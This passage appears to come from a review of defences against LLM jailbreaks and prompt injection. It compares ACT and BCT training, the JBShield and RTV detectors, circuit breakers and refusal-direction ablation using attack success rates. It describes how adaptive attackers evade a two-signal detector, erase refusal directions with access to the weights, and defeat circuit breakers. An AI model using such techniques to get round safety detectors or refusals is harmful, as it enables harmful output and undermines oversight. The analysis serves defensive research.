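| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0% | 2.0% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 98.1% |

On Gemma, ACT stopped 98% of the static attacks but almost none of the adaptive ones. A second table in the paper lists a 100% success rate for adaptive attacks on the defended Gemma models. Either way, ACT's result on static attacks did not predict how it would perform against a trained attacker.

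ACT still made most models more resistant to attacks than BCT did, but it sometimes made them less useful. GPT-OSS-20B trained with ACT completed the user's task without being hijacked in at least one of eight attempts on 39.8% of examples, compared with 68.5% when trained with BCT. The ACT-trained model therefore resisted some attacks but gave answers that were no use to the user.

Differences in the attackers' training may explain part of the gap between the injection and jailbreak results. The injection attacker was a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but it made about 19,200 attempts over 1,200 updates, while the jailbreak attacker made about a tenth as many over 45 updates. The injection attacker's reward gave it a usable signal by about step 200, long after the jailbreak attacker's training would have ended.

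The task itself may also be harder to defend. A jailbreak disguises a request that the model would otherwise refuse, and on the Qwen3 models ACT seems to restore that refusal. An instruction to print a word is harmless, so the model has no refusal to restore and must identify who gave the instruction. Giving the jailbreak attacker 19,200 attempts and 1,200 updates would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of attacker training.

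### A detector that requires two signals

Developers can also use hidden states to block prompts while the model is running. JBShield does this with two scores. The toxic score measures how far a prompt's hidden state lies along a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The jailbreak score measures how far it lies along a direction that separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds, presumably because the model will refuse a plain harmful request without help.

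JBShield's developers reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, even for a version of GCG they had adapted to their detector. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed stronger attacks with full white-box access to the model and the detector. They ran up to 600 search steps on each of 100 HarmBench requests. An attack succeeded if JBShield didn't flag the prompt and the SORRY-Bench judge rated the answer unsafe.

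They tried three goals for the search. The paper gives success as a share of the requests for which the search produced a candidate suffix. The last column gives the number of successes out of all 100 requests.

| What the search suppressed | Requests with a candidate suffix | Success among candidates | Successes out of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal direction | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| The toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
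| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

JBShield caught nearly all of the prompts that suppressed refusal alone. Suppressing the toxic score was enough to defeat the detector, even though the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix. Counted over all 100 requests, the combined search did no better than attacking the toxic score alone, although Derya and Sunar present it as the strongest attack and it has the highest percentage.

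Requiring both signals made JBShield's detector easier to evade, since the attacker had to suppress only one. Recalibrating it with 10 to 50 prompts of each kind didn't fix this. A second version of JBShield, which adjusts the hidden states when it detects either signal, did better but still let through up to 30.7% of attacks.

Derya and Sunar then built their own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). For each prompt, it computes the cosine between the hidden state and the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far these numbers are from those of ordinary prompts, both harmful and harmless. This distance accounts for how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. For a single number with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 0.4 would be at a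 distance of 3. The median distance was 2.7 for ordinary prompts of both kinds and 7.1 for the attacks on JBShield.

The attacker has to suppress the refusal direction to get a harmful answer, but doing so makes the profile look unusual. When the attacker had full knowledge of RTV, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

This is encouraging but preliminary, because Derya and Sunar designed both RTV and the attack on it. JBShield's developers had also run an adaptive test of their own detector and found no weakness. RTV's distance measure doesn't guarantee robustness either. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work in which attackers searched for harmful answers whose hidden states looked ordinary, and so evaded detectors that applied the same measure to raw hidden states.

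JBShield and RTV don't train the model, but their results matter for latent rewards because a developer might train with a probe and then keep using it as a monitor. An attacker with the weights could then search for prompts that satisfy the probe, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with their probe on Vicuna-7B.

### Attackers who can edit the model

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can attack it without a jailbreak prompt, by changing the hidden states as the model runs, editing the weights or training the model further. Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals by erasing one direction from the hidden states, and Qi and colleagues did so by training for six gradient steps. An attacker who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use these methods, so the results belong in a separate category.

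An intermediate case is an attacker who replaces the input tokens with arbitrary vectors. Derya and Sunar report that Schwinn and Geisler used such an attack to reach a 100% success rate on both released circuit-breaker models. Schwinn and Geisler needed to make only three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation.

Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) asked in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* whether training can make the refusal direction harder to erase. Attackers usually find this direction using a difference of means, and the paper's training method, mean matching, penalises that difference at every layer. A second loss, knowledge distillation, keeps next-token probabilities close to the original model's so that the trained model doesn't refuse everything.

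The main test on Llama-3.2-1B used a repeated version of the usual attack, which erases one direction, measures the averages again in the altered model, and erases the next. The score was the number of directions the attack had to erase before the model reliably refused fewer than 30% of 500 harmful prompts. A separate attack used gradients to optimise a whole set of directions at once. A safety classifier judged only whether each answer was a refusal, so an answer that counts against the model may still be useless to the attacker.

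| Model | Harmless prompts refused, no attack | Directions needed in the repeated attack | Harmful prompts refused, 1 optimised direction erased | Harmful prompts refused, 16 optimised directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.8% | 4 | 53.0% | 26.8% |
| Mean matching with distillation | 3.6% | 11 | 68.0% | 17.6% |
| ReFAT, one pass | 23.8% | 9 | 60.0% | 75.8% |

Mean matching looks like a clear improvement by the number of directions when the repeated attack skips the last fifth of the layers, as in earlier work. When Merchan and colleagues searched every layer, three directions were enough to defeat the mean-matching model. Training seems to have moved the easiest directions into layers that the usual attack doesn't search.

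The wider search didn't bring the original model below the threshold even with 20 directions. This reflects a weakness in that search, since the narrower one had already succeeded with four. An attacker would use whichever search works better, so the fair comparison is four directions for the original model and three for the mean-matching one. Mean matching also failed to help on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where two directions were enough before training and one was enough after.

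The ReFAT result needs similar care. Its refusal rate under the optimised attack rose from 60.0% when the attacker used one direction to 75.8% when the attacker used 16. Giving the attacker more directions shouldn't help the defender, since the attacker could choose extra ones that hardly affect the model. The search for 16 directions therefore probably stopped at a poor solution, and a better solution might lower the refusal rate to 60% or less. ReFAT also refused almost a quarter of harmless prompts before any attack.

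In a smaller experiment, Merchan and colleagues combined ReFAT's method with distillation. The model refused 97.0% of harmful prompts and 1.6% of harmless ones, and it still refused 77.6% of harmful prompts after one direction was removed from its hidden states. Its MMLU score fell from 45.9% to 42.2%, and the experiment had only one training run. This is probably the most promising lead in the study, but it still needs to be tested with more than one direction removed.

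None of this would stop a determined attacker. Linear probes still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts about 99% of the time in every version of the model, so each version still contained the information needed to find new directions. Merchan and colleagues point out that erasing even 20 directions takes very little effort for someone who has the weights.

### Comparing the results

For each method, the table shows the strongest test that has separate figures, excluding tests in which attackers can edit the model. All figures except CRAFT's are attack success rates.

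| Method | Strongest test | Attacker's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, length of search not given | Not stated | Harm score for answers 85.9% lower than before training |
| SIRL, Qwen2.5 models | Random search, length of search not given | Not stated | 11–29% |
| DPO, same study as SIRL | GCG | Gradients | 0–10% |
| Training on interrupted harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | GCG | Gradients | 19.0% |
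| Circuit breakers | Trained attacker, 160 attempts per request | Answers and token probabilities | 100% |
| ACT, Qwen3-8B | Trained attacker, 40 attempts per request after training | Answers | 0% |
| BCT, Qwen3-8B | Same as ACT | Answers | 30% |
| ACT, Gemma-4-E4B | Same as ACT | Answers | 33% |
| BCT, Gemma-4-E4B | Same as ACT | Answers | 57% |
| JBShield (detector), Llama-3-8B | Search designed for the detector, 600 steps | Full white-box | 53.4% of candidates, or 47 of 100 requests |
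| RTV (detector), Llama-3-8B | Search designed for the detector | Full white-box | 7% |

The last column isn't a reliable ranking of these methods, because the results for ACT (first) and circuit breakers (last) reflect the attackers at least as much as the defences. The attacker that beat circuit breakers had no safety training, had access to token probabilities and details of how the defence worked, and could practise on the request it was trying to break. ACT's attacker was a small chat model that received only text and had not been exposed to most of the test requests before. Nobody has reported results with the attackers swapped. Nasr and colleagues warn that even their own figures for different defences aren't comparable.

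The same attack can give very different results in different studies. PAIR succeeded against Llama-3-8B, before defence training, 8.9% of the time in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues and 62.4% of the time in the study by Yi and colleagues. That gap is larger than the improvement reported for most defences.

The figures also depend on how researchers count successes. BCT's 30% on Qwen3-8B is the share of requests for which at least one of 40 attempts worked. If the attempts were independent and the requests equally difficult, each attempt would have a 0.9% chance of success. CRAFT's figure is a change in an average score, and JBShield's 53.4% leaves out the 12 requests for which the search produced no suffix. The judges also differ, and include HarmBench's classifier with manual checks, StrongREJECT with a threshold of 0.5, and SORRY-Bench. Shen and colleagues used both phrase matching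 and language models, but don't specify which produced their figures for the search attacks.

Who ran each test may matter most. The figures for circuit breakers and JBShield come from outside researchers who were trying to break those defences. The developers of both had reported low attack success rates or none at all. In these tests, CRAFT, SIRL and RTV faced only attacks that their own developers chose. Irpan and colleagues introduced ACT, but the trained attacker used against it came from Shah and colleagues, who were adapting the method and arguing for it.

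The ACT and BCT rows come closest to a fair comparison, since the two methods shared models, training prompts, judge and type of attacker. ACT's lead is the best evidence that training on hidden states can protect a model against an adaptive attacker better than output-only training. But Shah and colleagues tuned ACT more closely than BCT and accepted a larger loss of general ability with it, so a better-tuned BCT might have stopped more attacks.
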